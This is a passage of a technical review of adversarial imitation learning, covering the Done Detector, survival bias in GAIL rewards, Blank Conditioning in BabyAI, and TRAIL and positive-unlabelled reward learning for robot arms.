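Partial demonstrations, which are negatives for the Done Detector, can also be used as positives. A discriminator that scores every step has to judge incomplete episodes, and a straightforward way to train it is to label each partial demonstration as expert behaviour and each partial agent episode as agent behaviour.

Żołna and colleagues tried this with ordinary GAIL and the full set of demonstrations. The success rate fell from 98.7% to 93.6% on GoToLocal, from 98.2% to 95.3% on PickupLoc and from 94.9% to 85.0% on PutNextLocal. They suggest that short pieces of a demonstration are hard to distinguish from failed agent episodes. After one step, for example, an expert who has turned left toward the key looks the same as an agent that turned left at random.

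The paper concludes that cut demonstrations should be used as negatives, but the experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that using them as positives was harmful, but it also added partial agent episodes to the negatives and did not test the Done Detector's labelling. The evidence for using cut demonstrations as negatives comes from the comparisons with and without the detector.

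*PixL2R* (2020) reports a similar effect in a different setting. Its network predicts whether a trajectory is related to a written description, and each partial trajectory has the same label as the complete trajectory it comes from. In preliminary experiments, training only on complete trajectories gave a lower error on new complete trajectories than training on both complete and partial ones.

### Survival bias

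Żołna and colleagues chose to reward the agent only at the end of an episode partly to avoid survival bias. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains how this bias arises when the discriminator rewards every step. The agent receives no reward after an episode ends, which is equivalent to receiving zero for every later step. An always-positive reward such as −log(1 − D) therefore encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while an always-negative one such as log D encourages it to end the episode as quickly as possible, whether or not it has done the task.

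Their example has three locations, which can be called A, B and the goal. The expert moves from A to B and then to the goal. The agent moves from A to B, back to A, to B again and only then to the goal. Suppose the discriminator has trained on these two paths until it is as accurate as possible:

- The move from A to B makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69.
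- The move from B to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.
- The expert never moves from B back to A, so D is 0 and the reward is 0.

With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. (Kostrikov and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which change the figures but not the comparison.) The loop earns more even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward move as wrong. The expert's path would earn more only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the last.

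An agent can even learn a task from the sign of the reward alone. In a simulation called Hopper, a one-legged robot has to keep hopping without falling. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning.

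In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) measured the same bias in MiniGrid, the grid-world software on which BabyAI runs. They disabled the Done action, so an episode could end only through an event in the environment or the time limit. With the positive reward at every step, the agent's episodes ran to the time limit, and it succeeded in 3% of episodes on the simplest task and in none on the other four.

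The negative reward worked perfectly on two tasks where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In a third task, opening any of the room's four doors ends the episode, but only opening the red one counts as success. A constant negative reward, with no learning in the discriminator, produced 38% success there, not far from the 25% expected from opening a door at random.

Kostrikov and colleagues treat the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, so ending an episode is no longer automatically worth zero. They also tried calculating the absorbing state's total value with a formula, but found this much less stable in practice. *LS-IQ* (2023) does use a formula, setting the value to r_A / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_A is the highest possible reward on expert data and the lowest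 on the agent's.

An absorbing state does not distinguish one way of ending an episode from another. On the four-door task, Jena and colleagues' version of the method opened the red door in only 26% of episodes. They recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and achieved 91–100% success on all five tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that this formula can teach the agent to end its episodes early, because the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert early in training, making most rewards negative.

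In the BabyAI study, the agent receives a single reward at the end of the episode, and nothing if it never chooses Done. This removes the incentive to loop. Discounting still makes an earlier reward worth slightly more, so an agent that can end its own episodes has a small incentive to stop early. The Done Detector counteracts this by reducing the reward for stopping early.

### Letting the agent end the episode

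A standard BabyAI episode ends when the agent completes the instruction or runs out of time. *Action Obj Door*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for a simple BabyAI level, lists the done action as unused. An agent learning without the programmed reward should not rely on this automatic ending, because it would reveal when the agent had succeeded.

The documentation for imitation, a software library of imitation-learning methods, warns about this kind of leak. It recommends testing such methods only on fixed-length episodes, and by default the library blocks GAIL training on tasks whose episodes vary in length. According to the documentation, Kostrikov and colleagues' absorbing state does not remove the leaked information and only lets every method exploit it equally.

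Żołna and colleagues instead had the agent end the episode itself by choosing Done. This choice reveals the agent's own judgement and nothing about the programmed check. The demonstrations do show when the bot stopped, but it is reasonable to expect an expert to provide that information.

With Agent FC and the Done Detector on 1/8 of the demonstrations, training agents without the option to end an episode reduced their success rate from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal, from 99.2% to 47.3% on PickupLoc and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal. Other methods and dataset sizes gave similar results, so the drop is not specific to the Done Detector.

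Żołna and colleagues explain that ending episodes early gives the agent more episodes for the same number of steps. If episodes always ran to a 60-step limit, for instance, an agent that finished the task in six steps would spend nine-tenths of its practice on steps that no longer mattered. Training stopped after at most 48 hours, so some of the drop may reflect unfinished training. An agent that has to continue after completing a task could also undo its work or produce an episode unlike any demonstration. The success rates do not show how much each cause contributed, but they suggest that fixed-length episodes would have hurt performance here.

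### Failures the detector may miss

Suppose the instruction is "pick up the yellow key", and the agent picks up a red ball and chooses Done. The detector's training data contains no finished episode with the wrong instruction, so its loss does not directly determine how to score this one. Żołna and colleagues argue that the loss forces the detector to use both the trajectory and the instruction. That seems doubtful on PickupLoc, where the bot normally picks up an object only at the end of a demonstration. A detector could separate most cut episodes from complete ones by checking whether the agent has picked up anything. The instruction matters more on GoToLocal, where the agent may face other objects on the way and only the instruction identifies which one it should stop at.

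A simple test would be to give the trained detector complete demonstrations with swapped instructions. If the scores stay high, the detector is ignoring the instruction, and only the main reward can penalise an agent that finishes the wrong task.

One classifier can also learn both distinctions. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) trains a robot's reward classifier on the first and last images of each episode. Some negative examples pair the images with a different instruction, and others keep the instruction but swap the two images, so the episode appears to run backwards.

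Truncated demonstrations also leave out some near misses. A demonstration stopped one step early is close to success, but it still shows competent behaviour. An agent may fail in ways the expert never does, such as dropping the ball one cell away from the key. *PAKT* (2026) uses a classifier to detect success in robot assembly tasks and, like a pretrained Done Detector, keeps it fixed while the policy learns. Its negative examples deliberately include incomplete insertions, unevenly seated parts and contact with the wrong slot. According to the paper, these examples reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable. However, someone has to operate the robot to produce them, whereas truncating demonstrations requires no new data.

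The rule that every cut is a failure may also be wrong in other tasks. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) used human annotators to label 101,789 robot demonstrations frame by frame, marking a frame positive if the task was solved in it. If an operator fits a gear and then holds the arm still for a second, every cut during that second is a successful episode with a negative label, so the false negatives return. The annotators also changed the label back to negative if the robot accidentally undid the task later in the episode, so a cut can be a success even when the complete episode is a failure.

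### A possible shortcut through the last action

The discriminator in the BabyAI study receives the agent's actions as well as its observations, and every complete demonstration ends with Done. Żołna and colleagues do not report whether the cut demonstrations also end with Done. If they don't, the detector can perfectly separate complete demonstrations from cut ones by the last action alone, without checking whether the task is finished.

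*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies simulated robot episodes wrongly recorded as successes. It avoids a similar problem by not editing labels to create artificial failures. A detector trained on such failures would learn the editing rule instead of the signs of a real failure.

In BabyAI, the agent has to choose Done to receive any reward, so a detector that relied only on the last action would give a high score to every rewarded episode, including those where the agent stopped in front of the key. The success rates are some evidence that the detector did not do this. Expert FC rose from 53.1% to 99.6% on PutNextLocal, which would be unlikely if the detector gave finished and unfinished tasks the same score. Such a detector could still have helped a little, because a constant bonus for choosing Done would encourage a beginner to end its episodes and so get more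 practice.

One could test whether the trained detector uses the shortcut by adding Done to early cuts and scoring them. In the six-step example, the four-step cut followed by Done is what an agent would produce if it walked up to the key and gave up. A high score would show that the detector relies on the last action.

Retraining with Done at the end of every negative would remove the shortcut. The five-step cut would have to be left out, because adding Done makes it identical to the complete demonstration, and the same episode would then appear with both labels. Episode length could be another shortcut, because the cuts of a demonstration are on average half as long as the whole. Comparing cut and complete demonstrations with the same number of steps would show whether the detector relies on length.

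## A discriminator that does not see the instruction

The Done Detector trains only on demonstrations, whole or cut short, so its data contains none of the mistakes that an agent makes. The other auxiliary discriminator in the BabyAI study, Blank Conditioning, fills this gap. It separates demonstrations from agent episodes with the instruction hidden. Żołna and colleagues replace every instruction in its training data with the same fixed blank, written c_∅, so its loss is

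L_Blank(D) = E_agent(−log(1 − D(c_∅, τ))) + E_expert(−log D(c_∅, τ)).

They replaced the instruction with a blank, which let them add this discriminator as another output of the network they already used for the others. In theory, they could have left the instruction out.

Blank Conditioning is meant to support Expert FC, whose main discriminator never trains on agent episodes. The blank reward is highest for episodes that look like the expert's on at least one instruction. It therefore draws the agent toward the kind of episode the main discriminator trained on, where that discriminator's scores are more dependable.

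In the earlier example, an agent walks up to a key and stops. The main discriminator scores this 0.93 and a real pick-up 0.95, so on the main reward alone, stopping short earns 89% as much as the pick-up. A blank discriminator might score the two episodes 0.05 and 0.5, since an ordinary success gets roughly 0.5 once the agent usually succeeds. Averaging the rewards from the two discriminators gives 1.36 and 1.84, so stopping short earns 74% as much. With the Done Detector instead of the blank discriminator, the figure was 45%. The Done Detector penalises stopping short more heavily because its score for a finished episode does not fall as the agent improves. But the blank discriminator keeps learning, so when the policy finds a new trick, the episodes that contain it become negative examples.

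### Why it cannot detect disobedience

Let s be a room and q(c | s) the probability that the instruction there is c. Over all instructions, the expert's episodes in that room have the distribution

p_E(τ | s) = Σ_c q(c | s) p_E(τ | s, c).

Now take an agent that ignores its instruction. In each room it draws a replacement c′ with probability q(c′ | s) and carries it out exactly as the expert would. Its episodes have the distribution

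p_A(τ | s) = Σ_c′ q(c′ | s) p_E(τ | s, c′),

which is the same sum with a different letter. The best blank discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 for every episode, and the agent earns 0.69 each time, just as an obedient agent would. If the room contains eight different objects and each is equally likely to be the target, the agent reaches the right one in an eighth of its episodes. A worse agent could arrange the objects in a circle and always go to the one after the object named. It would never succeed, and it would still earn 0.69.

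Better training cannot remove this limitation. Any score computed without the instruction is a function f(τ) of the episode τ alone, so its average for an agent A is Σ_τ p_A(τ) f(τ), where p_A(τ) is how often the agent produces τ. The average depends only on these frequencies, not on which instruction the agent had during each episode.

The proof assumes that the agent chooses each task as often as the expert would meet it. An agent that always goes to the nearest of the eight objects breaks this assumption, because it produces that kind of episode eight times as often as the expert. D then falls to 1/9 and the reward to 0.12, so Blank Conditioning can discourage an agent from always doing the same easy task.

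The same mechanism can also reward disobedience. Suppose balls, keys and boxes are each the target in a third of the demonstrations, but the agent goes to a ball in only a twelfth of its episodes and divides the rest equally between keys and boxes. The ideal blank reward is log(1 + p_E / p_A), which gives 1.61 for going to a ball and 0.55 for going to a key. When the instruction is "go to the yellow key", the agent therefore earns more blank reward by going to a ball. A good main reward outweighs this difference. If it is 2.9 for the right object and zero for a wrong one, as in the idealised GoToLocal example, the average of the two rewards is about 1.7 for the key and 0.8 for the ball. With a weak main discriminator, the ball could have the higher average.

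Image generation offers a practical example of the same blindness. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained networks to turn one image into another, such as an aerial photograph into a map. When their discriminator received only the output, it did not penalise a mismatch with the input, and the generator produced nearly the same output for every input. An ideal goal-blind discriminator would at least have penalised the lack of variety. The approach worked once another term in the loss tied the output to the input.

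Hiding the policy's input from the discriminator does no harm when that input is not an instruction. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes a method for learning from demonstrations that mix several strategies. The policy receives a code c and learns to use a different strategy for each value, while the discriminator does not see the code. Nobody assigns strategies to codes in advance, so the policy cannot use the wrong strategy for a code.

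### How it relates to the two main rewards

The ideal log-odds of Agent FC are M + B, where M, the log-odds of Expert FC, measures how well an episode fits its instruction, and B, the log-odds of the blank discriminator, measures how expert-like the episode is regardless of instruction. Blank Conditioning thus supplies the B that Expert FC lacks. Agent FC already contains B, so adding Blank Conditioning to it gives M + 2B, which adds no new information and gives the instruction less weight relative to general resemblance to the expert.

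Miyato and Koyama (2018), in *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, derived the corresponding split for an ordinary discriminator of images and their labels. One term depends on how well the label fits the image, and the other ignores the label. They built this sum into the discriminator's structure and trained it on pictures from 1,000 categories. The resulting generator's images had an inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, of 29.7, compared with 21.1 when the discriminator received the label as an extra input.

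Miyato and Koyama also tested an older design, AC-GAN, which is closer to Expert FC with Blank Conditioning. It combines a discriminator that judges realism without the label and a classifier that predicts the label from the image. With 1,000 categories, the generator produced a single image for most of them. Miyato and Koyama suggest that such classifiers encourage images that are especially easy to classify, even if they don't reflect the range of real images. The match with Expert FC is imperfect, since AC-GAN's classifier also trains on generated images. Still, the result suggests that a generator can exploit one of two scores even when the two together contain the right information.

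The identity is also only a guide to the BabyAI results, because Żołna and colleagues average −log(1 − D) and not the log-odds. For log-odds x, that reward equals log(1 + eˣ), so Expert FC with Blank Conditioning gives

½ log(1 + e^M + e^B + e^(M+B)),

while Agent FC gives log(1 + e^(M+B)). The extra terms matter when an episode fails completely on one part. An agent that behaves like an expert but goes to the wrong object has an M of minus infinity and a B of zero. It earns nothing from Agent FC and 0.35 from the average. The identity further assumes ideal discriminators, which is a strong assumption with a few thousand demonstrations.

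A single discriminator can instead learn from both kinds of negative example. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, distinguish images that are unrealistic for any text from realistic images that do not match their text. They observe that early in training the discriminator can reject generated images as implausible without using the text, and needs the text only once the images improve. So they give half the weight of their negatives to generated images with the text they were made for, and half to real images with the wrong text, which correspond to Expert FC.

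In the idealised GoToLocal task with 18 targets, such a discriminator would give a perfect agent's episodes a score of 36/55, or about 0.65, compared with 0.5 in ordinary GAIL and 0.95 in Expert FC. It would also train on the agent's failures with their true instructions, which neither form of Fake Conditioning does. But it would label the agent's successes as failures too, so some false negatives would return.

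### Mixed results in BabyAI

The table gives success rates in percent without Blank Conditioning, then with it.

| Level and share of demonstrations | Agent FC | Expert FC | Agent FC and Done Detector | Expert FC and Done Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, 1/64 | 90.3 → 64.2 | 89.0 → 94.5 | 98.9 → 94.6 | 99.4 → 99.3 |
| GoToLocal, 1/8 | 99.6 → 99.2 | 99.4 → 99.7 | 99.7 → 99.5 | 99.7 → 99.6 |
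| GoToLocal, full | 99.5 → 99.7 | 99.4 → 99.8 | 99.8 → 99.7 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
| PickupLoc, 1/64 | 89.5 → 85.3 | 72.5 → 88.9 | 96.5 → 96.8 | 93.1 → 93.2 |
| PickupLoc, 1/8 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 87.3 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 99.5 | 95.8 → 97.4 |
| PickupLoc, full | 99.5 → 99.4 | 94.6 → 94.1 | 99.3 → 99.4 | 96.7 → 97.3 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/64 | 91.4 → 59.4 | 91.0 → 37.6 | 98.2 → 81.5 | 96.9 → 95.6 |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 99.1 → 98.9 | 97.9 → 83.3 | 99.6 → 99.4 | 99.0 → 94.4 |
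| PutNextLocal, full | 99.1 → 99.5 | 53.1 → 78.5 | 99.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 98.1 |

With at least 1/8 of the demonstrations, Blank Conditioning changes no success rate for Agent FC by more than 0.4 points, so it looks redundant, as the identity implies. With 1/64, however, it lowers success by 26.1 points on GoToLocal, 32.0 on PutNextLocal and only 4.2 on PickupLoc.

The identity predicts that Blank Conditioning will bring Expert FC's results close to those of Agent FC alone. This happens on GoToLocal at every dataset size. On PickupLoc with the smallest dataset, success rises from 72.5% to 88.9%, less than a point below Agent FC. With the larger datasets it stays about five points below. The prediction fails on PutNextLocal, where, with the smallest dataset, Expert FC with Blank Conditioning succeeds in 37.6% of episodes and Agent FC in 91.4%. Blank Conditioning also lowers Expert FC's success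 on that level with 1/8 of the data. With the full dataset it raises success, but only because Expert FC alone had done so badly.

Each figure is an average of three runs, so a single failed run can have a large effect. Two runs at 90% and one at 12%, for example, could produce the 64.2% for Agent FC on GoToLocal. A single failed run cannot explain the 37.6% for Expert FC on PutNextLocal, because at most one of its three runs can have finished above 57%.

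Blank Conditioning does less harm in most cases when the Done Detector is added, but it also helps little. Its largest gain in the last two columns is 1.6 points, for Expert FC on PickupLoc with 1/8 of the data. Its largest loss is 16.7 points, for Agent FC on PutNextLocal with the smallest dataset. Averaging probably explains some of the reduction in harm, since the blank score makes up half of the reward without the Done Detector and a third with it. Agents that received both main rewards lost 7.7 points on PutNextLocal with the smallest dataset when the blank score was a third of the reward, and 6.9 points when the Done Detector reduced it to a quarter. Żołna and colleagues conclude that adding Blank Conditioning is never significantly better when the Done Detector is already used, and they leave it out of their preferred method.

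### False negatives or memorised demonstrations

Blank Conditioning labels every agent episode as negative, as ordinary GAIL does, and Żołna and colleagues suspect that the resulting false negatives are the main reason it does worse than the Done Detector. They had expected little harm, because the main discriminator trains on data largely free of false negatives and should remain informative when the agent is good. However, the shortfall is large with the smallest datasets.

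Even some failed episodes are mislabelled when the discriminator does not see the instruction. An agent that walks competently to the wrong object has not followed the instruction, but its episode is as good an example of expert behaviour as any demonstration when judged without the instruction.

*TIME* (2020) raises a similar concern about text-to-image training, arguing that penalising a generated image that already matches its text may confuse the discriminator and make it worse at checking matches. It therefore penalises generated images strongly at first, then adjusts the penalty according to how confidently the discriminator recognises real matching pairs. A comparable change in BabyAI would be to reduce the weight of the blank reward as the agent improves.

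False negatives alone do not explain why the blank discriminator harms Agent FC mainly when trained with 1/64 of the demonstrations. With 1/8, the agents succeed in about 99% of episodes, so nearly all the discriminator's negatives are successes by the end of training, yet it does almost no harm. False negatives would not mislead an ideal blank discriminator either, since it would give a perfect agent the same reward for every episode. The discriminator misleads the agent only if it can tell the agent's successes from the demonstrations.

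It could do this by memorising the demonstrations, which is easier when there are few of them. At 1/64, Agent FC loses least on PickupLoc, the level with the most demonstrations, although three levels are too few to establish a trend.

Studies of image generators show how this kind of overfitting develops. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020) trained the same generator on subsets of large image collections. Every run began the same way, but image quality eventually started to fall, and it did so earlier with less data. The discriminator's scores for real and generated images moved further apart, while its accuracy on real images not used in training dropped. *Deceive D* (2021) found the same growing gap in scores with 7,000 images, a tenth of its full dataset, and describes the overconfident discriminator's feedback as meaningless.

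Agent FC's main discriminator uses the same few demonstrations as positives, so it could memorise them too. But it can also reduce its loss by checking whether the episode fits the instruction, which remains useful even when the agent performs well. The blank discriminator, however, has no task-related difference left to learn once the agent behaves like the expert.

Evidence from imitation learning is less clear. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) reports that adding noise to the expert data helped, especially with few examples, because otherwise the discriminator could always distinguish the expert from the policy. However, Orsini and colleagues used only 11 demonstrations per task and got excellent results on the easier tasks without explicitly regularising the discriminator. Their discriminators judged single steps, but a recurrent network that reads a whole episode has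 more detail it could use to recognise a particular recording.

Memorisation would not necessarily harm the agent either. If the blank discriminator scored every agent episode near zero, its reward would be almost constant, and averaging would only halve the main reward. To reduce success by 26 points, its scores probably have to favour some agent episodes over others for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a chance resemblance to a memorised path. Both explanations can therefore be true. The labels on successful episodes train the discriminator to find a difference, and a small dataset makes irrelevant differences easier to use.

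The study does not separate these explanations, but further experiments could. One would apply Oracle Filtering only to the blank discriminator, removing the agent's successes from its negatives and leaving the main discriminator unchanged. If the losses at 1/64 then disappeared, false negatives would be necessary for the harm. If they remained, memorisation or the weighting of the rewards would be a more likely explanation. The filter would also need to remove competent episodes that carry out the wrong instruction, because these are false negatives for a discriminator that does not see the instruction.

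A complementary experiment would keep the false negatives and train the blank discriminator on the full set of demonstrations, while the main discriminator still trained on 1/64 of them. An improvement would suggest memorisation. A simpler check is to score demonstrations kept out of training. If the blank discriminator scored them like agent episodes, it would have learned to recognise particular recordings.

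Changing one feature at a time can show which detail a discriminator uses. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), an imitation benchmark based on a game with a peg and a ball, changed only the distance between the two. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew, so it had learned that experts stay near the ball. The trained agent still played poorly, although the discriminator's accuracy of 55–60% suggested that expert and agent were hard to distinguish. In BabyAI, one could vary the order of turns and steps in a successful episode and see whether the blank score changed.

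If memorisation turns out to be the cause, image generation offers remedies. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes a method that alters every image the discriminator sees, real or generated, and increases the alterations when it detects overfitting. A BabyAI version could mirror episodes at random, swapping left and right in both the observations and the turn actions. For the main discriminator, instructions such as "pick up the box on your left" would then have to be reworded to match. The blank discriminator would not have this problem, because its instruction is always blank.

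## Robot arms: when the discriminator learns an irrelevant difference

Memorised demonstrations are only one possible explanation for the harm Blank Conditioning does in BabyAI. A year earlier, in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) had observed discriminators memorising demonstrations when simulated robot arms learned from camera images. The discriminators told expert from agent by features unrelated to the task, such as where unused blocks lay on the table. The agent then receives a low reward whatever it does, which is the opposite of gaming.

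### How an irrelevant difference takes over

In one task, lift, the arm has to raise a red cube. A harder version, lift distracted, adds a blue and a green block that play no part in the task. The discriminator scores single frames without the actions, and the policy receives a reward of −log(1 − D) at every step.

The discriminator can use the cube's height to tell expert from agent only until the agent learns to lift the cube. As in BabyAI, it then relies on other differences, such as the starting arrangement of the blocks. The 100 human demonstrations contain 100 starting arrangements, few enough for a network to memorise. The agent's episodes usually start from other arrangements, which the agent cannot control.

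A simplified calculation of the reward assumes that the arrangement of the blocks is independent of the arm's behaviour, so that p_E / p_A for a frame is the ratio for the behaviour multiplied by the ratio for the arrangement. Behaviour nine times as common in the expert as in the agent would normally earn log(1 + 9), or 2.30. If the arrangement is a thousand times rarer in the demonstrations than in the agent's episodes, the same behaviour earns 0.009. With that arrangement, behaviour nine times rarer in the expert earns 0.0001 instead of 0.11. Good behaviour still earns more than bad, but the difference is tiny. A real discriminator may not learn even this difference, because once it can separate the frames by arrangement, using information about the cube would barely reduce its loss.

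Żołna and colleagues tested the extreme case by giving every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. An agent can still learn a little from this, probably because its policy also trains on stored demonstrations. On lift, it earned about half as much task reward as an agent trained with TRAIL, the paper's method. On lift distracted, it averaged less than 5 out of a possible 200.

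### Frames that should look the same

The Done Detector adds a distinction that the reward should reflect. TRAIL instead specifies a distinction that the reward should ignore.

The designer chooses two constraint sets, one of frames from demonstrations and one of frames from agent episodes, that differ only in irrelevant features. By default, these are the first 10 frames of each episode, which cover one second on the study's Sawyer arm and half a second on its Jaco arm. The cube is still on the table in these frames, so a discriminator could not use its height to tell the sets apart, but it could use the arrangement of the other blocks or a difference in the gripper's colour.

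Each update of the discriminator then has three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary GAIL loss, L(D), on frames drawn from expert and agent episodes.
2. Classify equal numbers of expert and agent constraint frames, counting a frame as expert if D is at least 0.5, and measure the accuracy a.
3. If a is at least one half, subtract the loss on the constraint frames. Otherwise, leave that loss out.

The discriminator therefore minimises

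L_TRAIL(D) = L(D) − 1[a ≥ ½] L_constraint(D),

where 1[a ≥ ½] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

Because of the minus sign, the update makes the discriminator worse at separating the constraint frames, so it unlearns the features it was using to separate them. The accuracy condition stops this once accuracy falls to chance. Without that condition, the discriminator could lower its loss indefinitely by mislabelling the constraint frames with increasing confidence, which would still require the irrelevant features.

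The constraint sets can also come from a policy that moves at random in both the expert's and the agent's set-up. Random movement contains no task behaviour, but collecting it requires extra recordings and access to the expert's set-up. On a version of lift with distracting blocks and a recoloured gripper, the two kinds of constraint set worked about equally well.

### Ending episodes that score well

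TRAIL also uses actor early stopping, which reduces the number of successful frames among the negative examples. During training, TRAIL ends the agent's episode and starts a new one once the discriminator's score has exceeded the episode's median so far for 10 steps in a row. Frames showing the finished task then remain much more common in the expert's data than in the agent's, so the discriminator can keep using task completion to distinguish the two.

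Żołna and colleagues compared three stopping rules on lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another. The best rule used the true task reward, so it serves only as an upper bound. The rule based on the discriminator's score reached human performance on all three tasks. A fixed limit could also work well, but no single limit suited every task.

The score-based rule does not check for success. If the score rises steadily from the start, every new score exceeds the median, and the episode ends after about 10 steps, even if the arm has only begun to approach the cube. Early stopping could also leave a flaw in the discriminator uncorrected. If the agent finds a pose that the discriminator scores too highly, the episode soon ends, so few frames of that pose become negative examples. AGILE's practice of discarding the highest-scoring states has the same drawback.

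### Evidence from the robot experiments

Four of the tasks had no deliberately added irrelevant differences: lifting and stacking with the Sawyer arm, and stacking a banana and inserting a block with the Jaco arm. TRAIL reached the expert's level on all four. GAIL with early stopping did worse on each and failed completely at insertion. An agent trained on the true reward solved only the lifting task, probably because that reward is zero until the task is done.

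Other experiments tested whether irrelevant differences caused GAIL's failures. When the expert's gripper had a different colour from the agent's, GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, while TRAIL outperformed the expert. In another test, the agent's training episodes on the lift distracted task started from arrangements copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could not use memorised positions to tell the agent from the expert. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though the evaluation still used new arrangements.

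The most direct evidence comes from 25 demonstrations held out of training. GAIL's discriminator, trained with early stopping, scored the training demonstrations near 1 but the held-out ones below 0.5, as if they came from the agent. TRAIL's discriminator scored both groups about equally.

All these methods used image augmentation, which randomly crops and rotates the images, changes their colours and adds noise. The table gives the approximate best task reward (out of 200) in the first 12 hours of training.

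| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift distracted | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift distracted | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

The constraint raises the reward on lift distracted from 30 to 180 when combined with augmentation. Without augmentation it barely helps, possibly because the discriminator can satisfy the constraint on early frames and still memorise later ones.

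Neither augmentation alone nor general regularisation is enough. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, improved GAIL slightly, but the agent still failed when distracting blocks were present. The discriminator needs the red cube's position to judge a lift, so a general limit on what it can learn cannot exclude only the positions of the other blocks.

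### What the constraint needs

TRAIL depends on frames known to contain no task information. On two Jaco tasks, using 1 to 20 early frames worked well, but performance gradually declined with more. After a second or so, the expert's arm is presumably moving toward its target, and the constraint then penalises the discriminator for recognising useful behaviour.

Early frames also don't contain irrelevant differences that appear later. For example, a human operator may hesitate before closing the gripper, or a shadow may cross the table halfway through the recordings. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that suitable constraint sets may be difficult or impossible to construct if the irrelevant differences change over time, but they argue that a set covering only some of the differences still helps. All their evidence comes from simulation.

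### Agent episodes as unlabelled examples

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Danfei Xu and Misha Denil address the same overfitting without requiring the designer to identify irrelevant frames. They argue that the discriminator should separate success from failure instead of expert from agent. Their method therefore treats the agent's episodes as unlabelled, and η is again the assumed share of successes.

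With the loss on failures rewritten as before, the full loss is

L_PU(D) = η E_expert(−log D) + max(−β, E_agent(−log(1 − D)) − η E_expert(−log(1 − D))),

where β is a small tolerance, set to zero in most of the experiments. The second argument of the maximum estimates the loss on failures, which cannot really be negative. A large network could nevertheless make the estimate extremely negative by memorising the demonstrations and pushing their scores toward 1. The maximum removes any benefit from doing so.

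Setting the derivative to zero, as for GAIL, gives the best discriminator as D = η p_E / p_A, capped at 1. In the earlier simplified case, where the discriminator can detect only success and the agent succeeds in a share s of its episodes, a success scores η / s, again capped at 1. With η fixed at 0.5, the score stays at 1 until the agent succeeds half the time, then falls to 0.67 at 75% success and 0.5 at 100%. GAIL's scores at 50%, 75% and 100% success are 0.67, 0.57 and 0.5. A fixed η therefore only delays the decline. Xu and Denil leave a changing η to future work.

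The experiments compared positive-unlabelled training with GAIL on a simulated walker and on lifting and stacking with a Jaco arm. On the walker, every version came close to the expert. On lifting, positive-unlabelled training learned faster than GAIL with augmentation and came close to the expert. GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer held-out lifting demonstrations as training went on, while the positive-unlabelled discriminator kept accepting all of them. On stacking, positive-unlabelled training beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the best possible performance.

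The advantage remained when the unused objects were shaped differently in the demonstrations than in training. However, the demonstrations came from a trained policy instead of people, and only the discriminator worked from images. The method also requires a good value of η. On lifting, the discriminator rejected nearly everything when η was too low and accepted nearly everything when it was too high. The chosen values were 0.25 for the walker, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking.

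The same loss can reduce gaming of a reward model trained on scored examples. The discriminator learns which states resemble the scored ones, and the agent receives the model's reward only where D exceeds 0.5. Without this check, one agent dropped the object it was supposed to lift and still earned a high reward, because its gripper was out of the camera's view. With the check, the reward disappeared as soon as the gripper left the view.

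Orsini and colleagues later compared seven ways to regularise a discriminator, including positive-unlabelled training, and found that spectral normalisation worked best overall. Their discriminators received measurements of the robot's state instead of images, though, so the comparison did not test how well each method stops a discriminator from relying on irrelevant visual differences.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

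Irrelevant visual differences still cause failures in adversarial imitation. Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained agents from videos whose lighting or colours differed from the agent's own surroundings. Three existing methods scored poorly under most of these mismatches. A fourth, which learns from recoloured images to ignore colour, scored 203 in the Full setting. Ramazzina and colleagues' method scored 898, close to the expert's score. It replaces each image with a map of where brightness has just risen or fallen, which removes most of the static appearance. The method would be a poor choice for an instruction such as "pick up the yellow key", where colour matters.

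In *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn that the features a discriminator uses to compute rewards can still contain information about the background and camera angle. Their method trains these features so that another network cannot tell whether a frame comes from the expert's environment or the learner's. Like TRAIL's alternative constraint sets, it uses recordings of random behaviour from both environments.

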